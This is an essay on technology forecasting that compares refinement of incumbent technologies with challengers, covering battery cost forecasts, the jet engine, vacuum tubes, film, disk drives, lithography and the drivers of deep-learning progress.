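Toyota was about five years from its target in 2017 and still four or five years from it in 2023. The remaining problems are mostly mechanical. Electrodes swell and shrink as the battery charges and discharges, which breaks their contact with a rigid electrolyte. Laboratories can keep the layers together by squeezing the cell, but the pressure needed is impractical in a car. Lithium metal also tends to grow needles, called dendrites, that can short-circuit the cell.

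These three companies are well-known cases of delay, so they cannot show how often such dates slip. Their engineers may also have privately expected later dates.

### What happened to the price

Sony began selling lithium-ion cells in 1991. In *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, Ziegler and Trancik (2021) found that the price per kWh had since fallen by about 97% after inflation. They had to combine 25 data series to establish this. A forecaster using only one of them could have found an annual price decline anywhere from 4.8% to 23%.

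In Ziegler and Trancik's combined series, prices fell 13% a year between 1992 and 2016, or 20% for each doubling of the cumulative market. These figures understate the improvement, because a battery that stores the same energy in less space is more useful in a phone or a car. Allowing for energy density raises the yearly rate to 17% and the rate per doubling to 27%.

The average price of complete lithium-ion packs fell 8% in 2025, to a record low of $108 per kWh. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the fall partly to excess factory capacity and fierce competition, so the drop reflects thinner profits as well as better technology. BloombergNEF forecast a further fall to $105 in 2026, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025).

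Instead the price rose to $117. According to Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, this was only the second yearly increase since the survey's records began in 2010. Demand for grid storage, American tariffs and a new Chinese tax pushed prices up. The price of packs for storage rose by 23%, and that of packs for electric cars by only 2%, to $104. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) gives the 2025 price as $111 in the new survey, which uses 2026 dollars. With the same adjustment, the forecast becomes about $108, so the actual price was 8% higher. Packs were still 92% cheaper than in 2010.

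### What forecasters expected in 2010

An error of 8% is tiny compared with the errors in forecasts from 2010. In January of that year, Boston Consulting Group's *Batteries for Electric Cars* forecast a fall from $1,000–1,200 per kWh to $360–440 by 2020, according to WardsAuto. The National Research Council expected even less progress. Inside Climate News' *2010 Will Not Be the Year of the Electric Car, Consultants Say* gives a shorter-range forecast from the market researchers at Pike Research. Two years later, McKinsey consultants modelled the cost of each part of a battery and published a much lower figure in the McKinsey Quarterly.

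| Forecast | Starting price | Expected price | Actual average | Expected ÷ actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pike Research, 2010 | $940 | $470 in 2015 | About $350 | 1.3 |
| Boston Consulting Group, 2010 | $1,000–1,200 | $360–440 in 2020 | About $140 | 2.6–3.1 |
| National Research Council, 2010, probable | $875 | $560 in 2020 | About $140 | 4.0 |
| National Research Council, 2010, optimistic | $625 | $400 in 2020 | About $140 | 2.9 |
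| McKinsey, 2012 | $500–600 | $200 in 2020 | About $140 | 1.4 |
| McKinsey, 2012 | $500–600 | $160 in 2025 | $108 | 1.5 |

All of them overestimated prices. The actual prices are averages from BloombergNEF's surveys, and adjusting for inflation would make the errors larger.

Some of the gap has other causes. Autoblog (2010) suspected that Boston Consulting Group's starting price was up to twice the true one, which would tend to make its forecast too high as well. Both 2010 forecasts for 2020 were also for plug-in hybrid packs of about 15 or 16 kWh. Small packs cost more per kWh because they spread the cost of the electronics and casing over fewer kWh, and the surveys' averages come mostly from larger packs. This could explain part of a fourfold error, but probably not most of it.

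Boston Consulting Group is the clearest case of underrating refinement. Its automotive chief, Xavier Mosquet, thought electric cars would need batteries at $200–250 to compete without subsidies. The Detroit Bureau quotes him as saying "we need to have breakthroughs in fundamental battery chemistry". Yet The Truth About Cars' *Major Study Confirms EV Batteries Too Expensive* (2010) notes that none of the companies his team interviewed expected new chemistries on a significant scale by 2020. The companies were right about that, but refinement brought the price below $200 anyway. The forecasters' mistake was to assume that only an invention could lower the price that far, rather than to be too optimistic about inventions.

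The National Research Council's committee argued that a steep early drop in cost was unlikely because manufacturers already made more than a billion lithium-ion cells a year and were "well along their learning curves". This was a sensible use of the experience curve, but it led to a mistaken forecast because a billion cells was a small output by the standards of the car industry. A good laptop-sized cell of the time held about 11 watt-hours, so a billion held 11 gigawatt-hours, enough for about 690,000 of the committee's larger hybrids. By 2024 the world was using about 90 times as much battery capacity a year.

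The committee also thought that the casing, cooling and electronics made up about half of a pack's cost and would not become much cheaper. In an $875 pack, those parts alone would cost about $440, three times the price of an entire average pack in 2020.

Extrapolating a simple trend would have given a better forecast. If prices had fallen from 2010 by the 13% a year that Ziegler and Trancik measured, a pack that cost $875 would have cost about $220 in 2020, and one that cost $1,100 about $270. Both figures are too high, but they are much closer to the actual price than $560 or $400. Nobody in 2010 had that exact rate, because it comes from data up to 2016. It also describes cells, not packs. A forecaster who chose the wrong data series could have extrapolated a much slower fall.

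The committee's pessimism affected its advice. It calculated that plug-in hybrids with a 40-mile electric range would need $408 billion in subsidies before breaking even in 2040. If batteries reached the Department of Energy's goal of $300 per kWh by 2020, the hybrids would need $24 billion and break even in 2024. The committee cited this difference to show how much technology breakthroughs could matter, but thought the goal very unlikely to be met. Average prices fell below the goal without a breakthrough. Even if cars had still used only half of their packs' capacity, as the committee assumed for early models, an average price of $140 per kWh would have meant $280 per usable kWh, still below the goal.

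Forecasters can be too pessimistic about a technology's cost and still overestimate how soon people will buy it. The Congressional Research Service's *Battery Manufacturing for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles* (2013) cites President Obama's forecast that Americans would buy a million plug-in vehicles by 2015. About 80,000 were on the road at the start of 2013, and the total didn't reach a million until 2018.

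### Where the savings came from

Ziegler, Song and Trancik took the falling cost apart. They compared a standard cylindrical cell, slightly larger than an AA battery, as manufacturers made it in the late 1990s and in the early 2010s. By their estimate, the cost of making it fell from $810 to $210 per kWh. Their model is an itemised bill, which in simplified form is

cost per kWh = (materials + casing + factory costs) / (energy per cell × share of cells that pass inspection).

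Because many of these items changed at once, the researchers measured each change by its logarithm and weighted it by the average size of the costs it affected, so that no change gets extra credit for coming last.

| Change | Share of the cost reduction |
| --- | --- |
| More charge packed into the same cell | 38% |
| Cheaper cathode materials | 18% |
| Lower factory costs per cell | 14% |
| Fuller use of the cathode's capacity | 9.5% |
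| Everything else | About 20% |

According to their data, the older cell held about 5.3 watt-hours and cost $4.26 to make, while the newer one held 10.9 and cost $2.29. Doubling the energy in a cell of the same size would have halved the cost per kWh even if the cost per cell had not fallen. Engineers doubled the energy by using electrode materials that held more charge, and by using thinner foils and thicker coatings, which made room for 40% more cathode material.

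The researchers then classified each change by the kind of activity behind it. They credited research and development with 54% of the saving, economies of scale with 30% and *learning-by-doing*, the improvements that come from routine production, with only 2%. They could not assign the other 14%. Chemistry and materials science accounted for more than 90% of the research and development portion, or about half of the total saving.

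This contradicts a popular account of the experience curve, in which costs fall because factories grow and workers get better at their jobs. Prices did fall as cumulative production rose, but much of the saving came from laboratory research. Growing sales may have mattered partly because they gave companies a reason to fund it.

The 2% for learning-by-doing is low partly because of how Ziegler and colleagues defined it. They counted anything that needed a laboratory or a pilot production line as research, including an engineer's trial of a thicker coating on a pilot line. Learning-by-doing covered little more than a fall in the share of material and cells that factories threw away. The researchers also used their judgment to divide the fall in the price of cathode material equally between research, scale and other causes. When they tried extreme alternative splits, research nearly always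 remained the largest contributor.

Most of this research was refinement, however, because it improved cells without changing how they worked. The finding is evidence against the view, held by some critics of the linear model of innovation among others, that refinement happens only in factories. A forecaster who ignored laboratory research because it was producing no new kind of battery would have missed about half of the savings.

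The balance between research and scale may have changed since 2015, when the data end. In an earlier study of solar panels, research dominated at first and scale took over later. Recent savings in batteries have also come from carmakers' switch to lithium iron phosphate cathodes, which store less energy but need no nickel or cobalt. The battery study covered only cells with high energy density, so it excluded cells with these cathodes.

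### Is a new cathode a refinement?

Lithium iron phosphate has a different crystal structure from the cobalt oxide in Sony's first lithium-ion cells, works at a lower voltage, and required a separate discovery. It still counts as a refinement in a forecast about car batteries, because lithium ions move between two electrodes as before.

The National Research Council noted in 2010 that companies made all the lithium-ion chemistries in essentially the same way, and it listed iron phosphate among the promising ones. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that this similarity in manufacturing helps explain lithium-ion's rapid progress. Engineers could often use new electrode materials in an existing design without changing the other parts, and experience with one type of cell helped with the next.

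Chemistry and materials science account for about half of the savings before 2015, so even if every new material counted as a breakthrough, at most that half could be attributed to invention rather than refinement. The true figure would be lower, because that half includes better processing of materials already in use.

Solid-state batteries are harder to classify because lithium ions still carry the charge and some designs keep an ordinary cathode. But the companies developing them present them as a replacement for today's batteries, so the companies' forecasts should count as forecasts about a challenger.

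### The challengers now

Batteries with a polymer electrolyte are the only solid-state type that has been in commercial use for long. The French company Blue Solutions put them in small cars and buses, but they have to run at about 70°C because the polymer conducts poorly at lower temperatures.

Sodium-ion batteries work like lithium-ion ones but use sodium, a much more common metal than lithium. They store less energy per kilogram, so they suit grid storage and cheap cars better than phones. The Chinese manufacturer CATL unveiled one in 2021 and planned a supply chain for 2023. In April 2025 it announced mass production for that December. Sodium's appeal depends on the price of lithium, which also keeps changing. *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (陆, 2026), a Chinese article on storage costs, quotes an executive at the energy company Envision who said that lithium carbonate had fallen from a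 peak of about 210,000 yuan a tonne to about 80,000.

Supporters of fuel cells have largely shifted their focus from cars to heavy trucks, where a battery's weight reduces the load a truck can carry and long charging stops cost money. Progress has been slow there too. Nikola, an American maker of hydrogen trucks, filed for bankruptcy in February 2025. Later that year, Daimler Truck postponed series production of its hydrogen truck from the late 2020s to the early 2030s because companies were building too few hydrogen stations.

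How strongly batteries compete with hydrogen fuel cells depends on the country. Kothari reports that batteries for buses and commercial vehicles cost $107 per kWh in China in 2026 but $207 elsewhere. A 600 kWh truck pack therefore costs about $64,000 in China and $124,000 elsewhere. A forecaster who compares hydrogen trucks with battery trucks at the higher price should ask how long that price will last.

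### The risk of lock-in

Lithium-ion could also keep winning because it is ahead, even if another technology would eventually be better. Economists call this *lock-in*. Suppose a new battery would cost 20% less than lithium-ion at the same cumulative production, and both have a learning rate of 20%. If lithium-ion is ten doublings ahead, the new battery starts out more than seven times as expensive. Even if lithium-ion stopped improving, the new battery would match its cost only after nine doublings, or 512 times its initial cumulative production, and no single buyer has a reason to pay the higher price until then.

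Ziegler and colleagues worry about this most for the electricity grid, where size and weight matter little. Lithium-ion improved under pressure from makers of phones, laptops and cars, who wanted light, compact batteries. A chemistry that didn't have to be light or compact might become cheaper faster. The researchers recommend public research into a wide range of chemistries, including ones that look expensive today.

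The risk is smaller for challengers that can share lithium-ion's factories or parts. Manufacturers can make sodium-ion cells with much of the same equipment, and a solid-state cell with a standard cathode benefits from every improvement to that cathode. Form Energy's iron batteries share much less, and the company has to find customers whom lithium-ion serves badly.

Lock-in is hard to prove because nobody can observe the price a neglected battery would have reached with 30 years of investment. Lock-in also makes forecasts harder to score. If lithium-ion beat magnesium partly because companies spent far more on it, forecasters who expected magnesium to succeed may have judged the chemistry correctly but failed to predict where companies would invest.

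## When trusting refinement was the mistake

A forecaster who always bet on the incumbent would have been right about the propfan and X-ray lithography but wrong about the piston aircraft engine. Piston engines improved rapidly in the 1930s and early 1940s, as most experts had expected, but jets replaced them in new fighters within about ten years of the first jet flight.

### The piston engine and the jet

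A piston engine burns fuel in bursts to turn a propeller, while a *turbojet* burns it continuously. The turbojet's compressor squeezes the incoming air, burning fuel heats it, and the hot gas spins a turbine that drives the compressor. The gas then rushes out of the back and pushes the aircraft forward.

In 1923 Edgar Buckingham of the US Bureau of Standards calculated that at 250 miles per hour, the highest speed anyone was then considering, a jet would burn about four times as much fuel as a piston engine with a propeller. *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a chapter of NASA's history of its Langley laboratory, faults his assumptions but not his analysis. One assumption was that an aircraft turbine would have to be as heavy as an industrial one.

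The speed he assumed mattered just as much. Propulsive efficiency rises as the aircraft's speed approaches that of its exhaust. If the exhaust leaves at 1,200 mph, efficiency is 34% at 250 mph but 59% at 500 mph. By 1939 a piston-engined aircraft had set a record of 469 mph. Better piston engines were making aircraft fast enough for jet engines to be worthwhile.

Few engine experts foresaw this. In a 1933 article on the next decade's engines, Roy Fedden of the Bristol Aeroplane Company wrote, "I do not anticipate any radical changes" (quoted in NASA, 2023). He thought a radically different engine would probably appear first in cars, since aircraft engines had developed from car engines.

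The best-known misjudgement came from a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, whose members included the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán. In June 1940 it reported that the gas turbine "could hardly be considered a feasible application to airplanes" because of its weight (quoted in SoftInWay's *Gas Turbine Technology in Aircraft Propulsion*, 2015). The committee thought a gas turbine would weigh at least 13 to 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with about 1.1 for piston engines.

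A German jet, the Heinkel He 178, had flown in secret ten months earlier. Frank Whittle's British engine flew on 15 May 1941. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (1982), the engine weighed 623 pounds, produced 850 pounds of thrust and drove its aircraft at 334 mph at 5,000 feet.

The committee's figures are in horsepower, so comparing this engine with them requires converting its thrust. Horsepower equals thrust in pounds times speed in miles per hour, divided by 375. Whittle's engine therefore delivered up to 757 horsepower, at which it weighed about 0.8 pounds per horsepower. A piston engine at 1.1 pounds per horsepower loses about a fifth of its power in the propeller, so it effectively weighs about 1.4. The jet was already lighter per horsepower at any speed above 200 mph. This calculation slightly overstates the jet's advantage,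 because thrust falls somewhat with speed and height. By 1944 the production version weighed 850 pounds and gave 1,600 pounds of thrust, or about 0.5 pounds per horsepower in a Meteor fighter at 410 mph.

The committee's figure makes more sense for ships. Simpson and Sawyer (1950), in *The Prospects of Gas Turbines in Naval Propulsion*, recall that when the Navy asked about ship engines, an Academy committee, apparently the same one, recommended building and testing a gas turbine. A destroyer's steam machinery weighed about 16 pounds per horsepower, so a turbine at 13 to 15 would have been competitive at sea. But a ship's engine has to last for years. The combustion chamber of Germany's main wartime jet engine needed replacing after 25 to 50 hours, which a fighter squadron could tolerate. By 1950 Simpson and Sawyer used 2 pounds per horsepower as a conservative figure for turbines adapted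 from aircraft, with a life of 500 hours.

| Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| 1923, Buckingham: jets will never be practical | A jet flew in 1939 |
| 1933, Fedden: no radical change in the next decade | Jets had flown by 1943 but none was in regular service |
| 1940, Academy committee: at least 13 pounds per horsepower | About 0.8 in 1941 and 0.5 in 1944 |
| 1941, British experts: no piston engines in fighters in 10 years, or in any aircraft in 15 | Nearly right for new fighters, much too early for airliners |

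Fedden's prediction, which NASA calls wide of the mark, was a nearly perfect forecast of the engines people would be using in 1943. It would have misled only someone deciding what to develop. General Hap Arnold, the head of the US Army Air Forces, heard the British prediction in April 1941 and wrote that October that he was "enthusiastic" but not "super-enthusiastic", because he had seen too many supposed revolutions in 30 years of aviation. His caution was reasonable too, since airlines were still buying piston-engined aircraft in 1956.

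American engineers had a particular reason to trust refinement. Invention & Technology's *The Jet Plane Is Born* argues that the turbocharger, which uses exhaust gas to pump extra air into a piston engine, worked so well in the United States that few people looked beyond it. In March 1942 General George Kenney said, "I defy the enemy to duplicate or copy our turbo within five years." Less than five months later, Germany flew the Me 262 jet fighter. It eventually reached 541 mph, about 70 mph more than the best conventional Allied fighters.

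The first American jet flew in October 1942 with a top speed of little more than 400 mph, and the best turbocharged piston fighters could beat it. Late that year, one engineer recalled, military leaders told the government's aeronautics researchers that the war would be fought with five piston engines and that work on jets could stop. The leaders were right about America's part in the war, since no American jet fought in it, but the country had to learn jet propulsion from a British engine.

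### A limit that theory shows first

In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), the historian Edward Constant coined the term *presumptive anomaly* for cases where the existing technology still works well, but science implies either that it will fail under future conditions or that a different system would do much better. Such an anomaly can give engineers a reason to replace a technology before it causes any problems.

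His main example is the propeller. A propeller tip moves forward with the aircraft as it rotates, so its speed through the air is √(forward speed² + rotational speed²). An 11-foot propeller turning 1,400 times a minute has a rotational tip speed of about 806 feet per second. At 250 mph, the tip moves through the air at 886 feet per second, or 85% of the speed of sound at 20,000 feet. At 450 mph, it reaches 1,042 feet per second, slightly above the speed of sound, where drag rises sharply and the propeller wastes much of its power. Anyone who expected aircraft to keep getting faster could have done this calculation years before fighters reached 450 mph.

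NASA's history disputes this account of the jet's origins, finding little evidence that the problem of propeller tips influenced Whittle or his German counterpart, Hans von Ohain. Both seem to have wanted a simpler engine better suited to flight, and neither had picked up the habits of car engineers. *Exploring Unknown Technology* is closer to Constant's view and credits the turbojet largely to aerodynamicists rather than engine specialists. The dispute matters less for forecasting than for history, because the limit could be calculated whatever motivated the inventors. At a 1935 conference in Rome, leading aerodynamicists seriously discussed flight at the speed of sound, which von Ohain later said should have terrified the engine makers.

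Telling a real limit from a false one is harder. Lithography experts also had a formula, and it misled them for decades because it contained quantities, such as the factory's tolerance for blur, that engineers could improve. Engineers cannot change the speed of sound, but the propfan's thin, swept blades later kept propellers efficient at speeds where those of the 1940s would have lost efficiency. A forecaster should check each term in a claimed limit to see whether engineers could change it. Buckingham's case against the jet would have failed that check because engineers could change both speed and weight.

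### Vacuum tubes and photographic film

A *vacuum tube* controls an electric current with a heated filament in an evacuated bulb. Tubes burn out, which is a nuisance in a radio but a fundamental problem in a computer. If a machine has 18,000 tubes that last 5,000 hours on average, one fails about every 17 minutes. Sceptics expected something like this failure rate from ENIAC, the American computer completed in 1945, which had about 18,000 tubes.

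ENIAC's engineers ran its tubes far below their rated power, and it lost one only about every two days. That implies an average tube life of some 860,000 hours, so refinement had improved reliability more than a hundredfold. This still wasn't enough for much larger computers, because one with a million such tubes would have failed about every 50 minutes and needed a power station to heat the filaments.

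The transistor, invented in 1947, does the same job as a vacuum tube in a small piece of solid material with no filament. In 1955, American manufacturers sold roughly 480 million tubes for radios, televisions and similar equipment, and fewer than 4 million transistors. Within about ten years, transistors were outselling tubes. Thomas Watson Jr., the head of IBM, recalled that his engineers resisted transistors as unreliable, so he gave the doubters transistor radios and challenged them to wear them out. RCA was still introducing a new miniature tube, the Nuvistor, in 1959. The doubters had compared a mature tube with an early transistor, the reverse of the mistake of comparing a future challenger with today's incumbent.

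Film is the more famous case, though its forecasters did better than is commonly believed. Steven Sasson of Kodak built a 10,000-pixel digital camera in 1975. When executives asked how long digital photography would take to compete, he estimated that it needed 2 million pixels and used Moore's law to predict that this would take 15 to 20 years. That 200-fold increase is 7.6 doublings, so he was assuming one doubling every two years or slightly longer. Two-megapixel consumer cameras arrived in about 1999, some 23 years later. In 1981 a Kodak study under Vincent Barabba, its head of market intelligence, concluded that digital could replace film but that the company had about ten years to prepare.

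Both forecasts were too early. World demand for film kept growing until about 2000, so Kodak's managers saw no decline for nearly a decade after Barabba's ten years were up. In 1996 the company launched Advantix, an improved film system that recorded extra information on the film. After the peak, according to Shigetaka Komori, who ran Kodak's rival Fujifilm, demand fell by more than 90% in ten years. That is at least 21% a year. The decline had been slow to start, and the costly mistake was to expect it to be gradual too.

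### When to switch: Foster and Christensen

In *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986), McKinsey consultant Richard Foster plotted a technology's performance against the effort spent on it and expected an S-curve. He advised companies to move to a new technology as the old one neared the top of its curve.

On a logistic curve, each unit of effort raises performance by a percentage proportional to 1 − P/L, where P is current performance and L is the limit. This factor is 0.5 at half the limit and 0.1 at 90% of it, so the same research budget buys a fifth of the percentage improvement. A challenger near the bottom of its own curve gains a far larger percentage from the same budget.

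Foster's rule requires an estimate of L, which is what the lithography experts got wrong. It also treats the slowdown as a property of the technology, when a company may have stopped trying. Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School found such a case in the heads that read and write computer disks. IBM moved early from ferrite heads to thin-film ones. Hitachi and Fujitsu kept refining ferrite and reached far higher densities than IBM had when it gave ferrite up. Switching early brought no clear advantage.

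Christensen's better-known argument, in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), concerns drive size. Makers of 14-inch drives for mainframe computers dismissed the first 8-inch drives because they held too little. Minicomputer makers bought them instead. The capacity of 8-inch drives grew by more than 40% a year, while the capacity that mainframe buyers wanted grew by about 15%. At those rates, a drive with a quarter of the necessary capacity would catch up in about seven years (ln 4/ln(1.40/1.15)). Two-thirds of the 14-inch manufacturers never introduced an 8-inch drive, and all of them eventually left the industry.

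For a forecaster, the useful comparison is with what buyers need. The 8-inch drive only had to become good enough for them, not overtake the best 14-inch drive, which was also improving. This is an exception to the moving-target test, and it favours challengers that are smaller, cheaper or more convenient.

Christensen's evidence is less general than his fame suggests. An 8-inch drive stored data in the same way as a 14-inch one, so the incumbents he studied lost to a refinement, and their defeat is weak evidence on whether new working principles win. In 2015 Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts about 77 examples from his books and found that only seven fitted all four elements of the theory. Gerard Tellis, whom the National Research Council quotes, blames the fall of established firms on their failure to see the mass market and their unwillingness to redirect assets, rather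 than on technology itself. Using a 2017 model of the disk-drive industry, Mitsuru Igami attributes at least 57% of the innovation gap between established firms and newcomers to the established firms' fear of damaging their own sales. In 2007 Christensen said his theory predicted that Apple would not succeed with the iPhone.

### The sailing ship effect

An old technology may also improve faster because a new one threatens it. W. H. Ward named this the *sailing ship effect* in 1967, claiming that sailing ships improved more in the 50 years after steamships arrived than in the previous 300. If the effect is real, a forecaster should predict faster improvement in the old technology as soon as a serious challenger appears.

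A commercial steamboat began running on the Clyde in 1812, but steam did not pass sail in registered British tonnage until 1883. This slow transition doesn't show that competition from steam made sailing ships better. John Howells re-examined the standard examples of old technologies improving in response to new ones in 2002 and concluded that the effect is rare at best. Sandro Mendonça argued in 2013 that many of the improvements in sailing ships came before steam was a serious rival on the same routes. Shipowners had enough reason to improve their ships because they were competing with one another.

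Measured gains can also be partly an illusion. Daniel Snow studied carburettors, which mix fuel and air in a petrol engine, as electronic fuel injection replaced them in the 1980s. The cars that still had carburettors became more efficient, partly because carmakers had kept carburettors in the models they suited best, which raised the average without improving the device. Carburettors also gained electronic parts developed for fuel injection, much as turbofans later used blade technology from the propfan. On this evidence, a forecaster should assume that a challenged incumbent will continue on its trend, unless there is specific evidence that it will speed up.

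### Missing parts and room to improve

Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor explain why some new technologies replace old ones in a year and others take decades. A new technology is rarely useful without *complements*, such as charging stations for an electric car, and it can't spread until the slowest of them is ready. The pace also depends on whether the old technology still has room to improve.

They developed the idea from lithography. Their *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography*, published in *Solid State Technology*, gives the time from each new machine's launch until it led the market by sales value.

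| Technology | Years to lead the market | Main problems to solve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proximity printing | 1 | None outside the machine |
| Projection scanner | 4 | Lens system, masks |
| 436 nm stepper | 4 | Lens, resist |
| 365 nm stepper | 6 | Lens glass |
| 248 nm light | 12 | Light source, lens, mask, resist |
| 193 nm light | About 11 | Light source, lens, mask, resist |
| X-rays | Never | Light source, mask |

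Machines that needed more new complements generally took longer. The most persuasive case is 248 nm light, where sales took off as the number of conference papers about its resist problems declined. Kapoor and Adner treat that decline as a sign that engineers had solved the problems, but researchers might also have moved on once the product was selling. The sample is also small, with only seven technologies from one industry.

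The 365 nm stepper breaks the pattern because it needed only new lens glass and minor changes elsewhere, yet took two years longer than its predecessor. This could be because the incumbent still had room to improve, as Nikon was still getting much finer features from 436 nm light in 1987. In a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article, Adner and Kapoor combined the two factors into four cases.

| | Incumbent has little room to improve | Incumbent has much room to improve |
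| --- | --- | --- |
| Challenger's complements are ready | *Creative destruction*: fast replacement | *Robust coexistence*: a long period of sharing the market |
| Challenger's complements are missing | *Illusion of resilience*: a long wait, then fast replacement | *Robust resilience*: the slowest replacement |

Inkjet printers quickly replaced dot-matrix ones because they worked with the same computers and paper. Paper maps seemed safe from satellite navigation until digital maps and cheap receivers were ready. Similarly, digital photography needed home computers, cheap memory, and either colour printers or the internet. Film's stable sales before these were ready were no evidence that it could compete afterwards.

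Whether it was a mistake to keep refining piston engines instead of switching to jets depended on the buyer. Fighters had little to gain from further work on propellers, and the main thing jets still needed was an alloy that could survive in the turbine, which wartime spending paid for. Airliners flew more slowly and needed engines that lasted thousands of hours, so piston engines remained a good choice for them for longer.

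It is hard to classify a technology in advance. In 2016, Adner and Kapoor put fully electric cars in the slowest of their four categories for replacing an older technology, because the cars needed charging stations and petrol engines were still improving. In 2025, battery-only cars took about 16% of the world market. Charging stations had arrived faster than expected in China and parts of Europe, and batteries had become much cheaper, a change the four categories do not directly account for.

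### How often challengers win

Nobody has a good general figure for how often a challenger replaces an incumbent technology, but lithography gives a rough count for one industry. Five technologies were candidates to replace ordinary light for printing chips: X-rays, direct electron beams, projected electron beams, ion beams and extreme ultraviolet. Only extreme ultraviolet succeeded, and it replaced ordinary light just for the finest layers.

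In 1976, Arnold Cooper and Dan Schendel studied seven industries threatened by new technologies. Diesel locomotives, transistors, ballpoint pens and jet engines largely displaced their rivals, but electric razors, nuclear power stations and synthetic leather did not. The new technologies that won took about 5 to 14 years from launch to outsell the old ones. Cooper and Schendel chose serious threats that had already reached the market, so an idea still in the laboratory is far less likely to succeed than their cases suggest. In a 2011 study of 36 technologies in seven markets, Ashish Sood and Tellis found that rivals often coexisted and that the lead in performance could switch between them more than once.

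Famous cases are a much worse guide. Suppose 100 challengers appear and 10 of them win. If books retell nine of the winners and five of the losers, a reader will conclude that challengers win 64% of the time. Forecasts are selected in the same way. The committee that dismissed the jet is remembered because it was wrong, while nobody collects examples of committees that correctly dismissed something else. Stories like those of the jet and film therefore show that incumbent bias occurs and how it works, but not how common it is.

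### Combining a trend with a chance of replacement

A forecaster can allow for both errors by extending the incumbent technology's trend and adding a yearly probability that something replaces it. If that probability is h, the chance of a replacement within T years is 1 − (1 − h)^T. When h is 3%, the chance is 26% within 10 years and 46% within 20.

Suppose the incumbent costs $100 and gets 3% cheaper each year. If a challenger arrives, it costs half as much as the incumbent at that time, then gets 10% cheaper each year.

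| Years ahead | Cost if the incumbent stays | Chance of replacement | Average cost if replaced | Overall average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | $86 | 14% | $37 | $79 |
| 10 | $74 | 26% | $26 | $61 |
| 20 | $54 | 46% | $14 | $36 |

The most likely cost after ten years is $74, and a forecast of $74 would be right about three times in four. The rest of the time, it would be nearly three times too high. The average of $61 is useful for a budget spread over many technologies, but the cost is never $61 in this example. A forecaster should therefore publish both possible costs and the probability of each, since a reader can't work them out from $74 or $61 alone. The median follows the incumbent's trend for almost 23 years, until the chance of replacement passes one half, and then drops abruptly to the challenger's cost.

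The weak point is h, the yearly chance of replacement, because there is little historical evidence for estimating it. Optical lithography printed the finest layers of chips from 1977, when experts first predicted its end, until about 2019. One replacement in 42 years suggests a rate of about 2.4% a year, but a single event is compatible with anything from less than 0.1% to about 13%.

A forecaster who knows the challenger can narrow the range, for example by looking at the complements Adner and Kapoor describe. If a necessary complement is at least five years away, h should be close to zero until it arrives, even if the prototype is impressive, and can rise steeply afterwards. If h is 1% a year for five years and 15% a year for the next five, the chance of replacement is 5% in the first five years but 58% over the full ten. A forecaster who tracked only the incumbent's sales in those first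 five years would see almost no sign of the change, like Kodak's managers in the 1980s.

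## What drove progress in deep learning

Forecasters can extend a trend more safely when they know what has been driving it, but experts disagree about what has driven progress in AI. *Deep learning*, the method behind nearly all current AI systems, trains neural networks with many layers. Some people attribute its progress since 2012 to a few inventions, while others attribute it to faster chips, better data and many small adjustments.

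### The landmark account and the accumulation account

Accounts of deep learning that focus on landmarks usually start with AlexNet, a neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs. With five guesses per picture, AlexNet failed on 15.3% of the pictures and the runner-up on 26.2%. The second landmark is the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all large language models now use. The third is the reasoning model, starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer.

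All three look less sudden given their history. AlexNet was a convolutional network, a type that Yann LeCun had trained to read handwritten digits in 1989. Its makers had far more data and computing power than LeCun did, with 1.2 million labelled photographs and two graphics cards built for video games. Attention, the main component of the transformer, dates from 2014, and reinforcement learning, which was used to train o1, is decades old. The accumulation account therefore stresses what made old ideas work, including chips, data, software that spreads training over thousands of processors, and patient tuning. *AI scaling*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these inputs, describes AI progress as "dominated by scale".

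But incremental improvement of an established method can also stall. Before 2012, many computer vision researchers were refining hand-designed features, which are formulas people wrote to detect edges, corners and textures. The winning ImageNet error rate fell from 28% in 2010 to 26% in 2011. Anyone who extended that trend would have predicted about 24% for 2012, nine points higher than the error rate of the neural network that won. Researchers who expected hand-designed features to keep their lead showed incumbent bias, although their mistake was understandable because neural networks had often disappointed people before.

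### Compute, loss and scaling laws

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a language model it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so training it took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

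Most of that work is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token. Its *loss* is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 200, and a loss of 2 to about 1 in 7. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness this one process of training a better predictor. (Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.)

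A *scaling law* describes how loss falls as compute C grows:

loss = E + A·C^(−α)

No model can get its loss below E, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest of the loss has the same form as the experience curve, with compute in place of cumulative production. If α is 0.093, ten times as much compute removes 19% of the loss above E.

Researchers measure a better method by its *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. If a new method needs 10²⁰ operations to match what an old one did with 10²¹, the gain is 10×.

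### The 22,000-fold estimate

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 1.7× a year. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved every eight months, for a total gain of 22,000×. Training compute had also grown about ten-million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more compute accounted for about 62% of the combined growth and better methods for 38%.

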